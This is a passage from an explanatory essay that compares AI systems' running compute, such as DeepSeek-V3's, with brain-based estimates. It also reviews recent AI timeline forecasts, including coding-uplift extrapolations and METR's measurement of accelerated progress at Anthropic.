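AI systems that perform human tasks give upper bounds too, and they already exist. The calculation requires a model's size and speed, which the leading American companies do not usually publish. Companies that release their models' weights generally do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek gave its speed as 60 tokens a second. Each parameter in use takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

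2 × 37 × 10^9 × 60 ≈ 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is less than half of the bottom of Carlsmith's range and less than 1/200 of his central figure, 10^15 FLOP/s. It leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier text, which becomes substantial in very long documents. DeepSeek-V3 is also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. But a model that used 20 times as many parameters for each token, at the same speed, would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, still a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

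AI systems now routinely do one of Carlsmith's three sample tasks from 2020, writing code to solve a complex software problem. Another task was to get a perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model built on a later version of DeepSeek-V3, had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90.

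DeepSeekMath-V2 earned that score by writing many candidate proofs, checking them and improving the best ones, so the calculation for a single stream of text understates the compute it used. If solving the exam in six hours took 1,000 simultaneous streams, each as demanding as DeepSeek-V3's, the system would need 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. Because this kind of search can bring a language model's running compute much closer to a brain estimate, it is risky to conclude from the single-stream figure of 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s that the brain estimates are far too high.

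The remaining task, reviewing a paper for Nature, is harder to score. An AI system can write a review in minutes, but there is no answer key to compare it with, and competent referees often disagree about the same paper.

Much of the brain also does work that a language model writing code does not, such as keeping the body balanced, guiding the hands and making sense of moving scenes. A fairer comparison would be between the model and only the part of the brain that does similar tasks, but nobody knows how large that part is.

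Learning is another omission. DeepSeek-V3's weights stay fixed while it works, so it does not learn lasting skills from a day's experience as a person does. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo names continual learning and AI systems' need for large amounts of data as two especially plausible limits of current methods. Computing power may not be the main obstacle to continual learning. If DeepSeek-V3 updated its weights by gradient descent after every token, its running compute would roughly triple, to about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, because working out the updates takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the token. But nobody knows how to make such updates teach new skills as reliably as a brain learns them, without damaging old ones.

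For tasks AI already performs, these calculations are better evidence than any brain simulation. But they provide no bound for the tasks AI cannot yet do, which are what still keep it below human level.

### Forecasts without a brain estimate

The success of AI systems has also changed how forecasters estimate the compute needed for human-level AI. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said it had better evidence about this than comparisons with the brain. It preferred to extrapolate AI systems' test results, especially the length of the software tasks they can complete.

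AI Futures Project credits the older method with a "surprisingly good track record", noting that in about 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. If those dates turn out to be right, the method will deserve only part of the credit, because two errors in Kurzweil's forecast partly cancel. He left out training compute, which made his date too early, and he did not foresee that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system, which made it too late.

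Some recent models still base their forecasts on the brain. GATE, a model of AI and the economy from Epoch AI, sets its training requirement the same way Biological Anchors does. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings.

One method in the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 uses coding uplift instead of a brain estimate. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could do all of a company's coding at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

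This calculation works the same way as the one with brain estimates and is about as sensitive to errors. At a doubling every five months, a tenfold error in the target would move the date by 17 months, compared with 12 to 22 months for a tenfold error in the requirement at the two faster growth rates for compute. But the likely error is smaller. The group's full model puts the target at 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months, while plausible brain estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. However, the starting value depends partly on surveys of employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Automated coding is also only part of human-level AI, so forecasting the rest requires further assumptions.

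In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. None of the six methods listed in their summary uses a brain estimate. The methods extrapolate quantities such as AI's skill at choosing experiments, the speed-up that AI company staff report, and the share of research tasks AI has automated at Anthropic.

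Most of the change came from one measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the measurement could still turn out to be misleading.

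In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose 2023 model took its training requirement from Cotra's method, called METR's report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) surveys reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including those of many sceptics and of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Karthik Tadepalli, one of the sceptics, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report measures how far AI has automated AI research, not whether that automation leads quickly to AI that surpasses experts in everything else. People who expect a slower transition often think the bottleneck will be collecting data in other fields. He also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from having more compute for experiments,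 not only from AI's help. If data collection is the bottleneck, the date depends on how quickly developers can gather experience in fields such as medicine or management, and a more accurate brain estimate would not help predict that.
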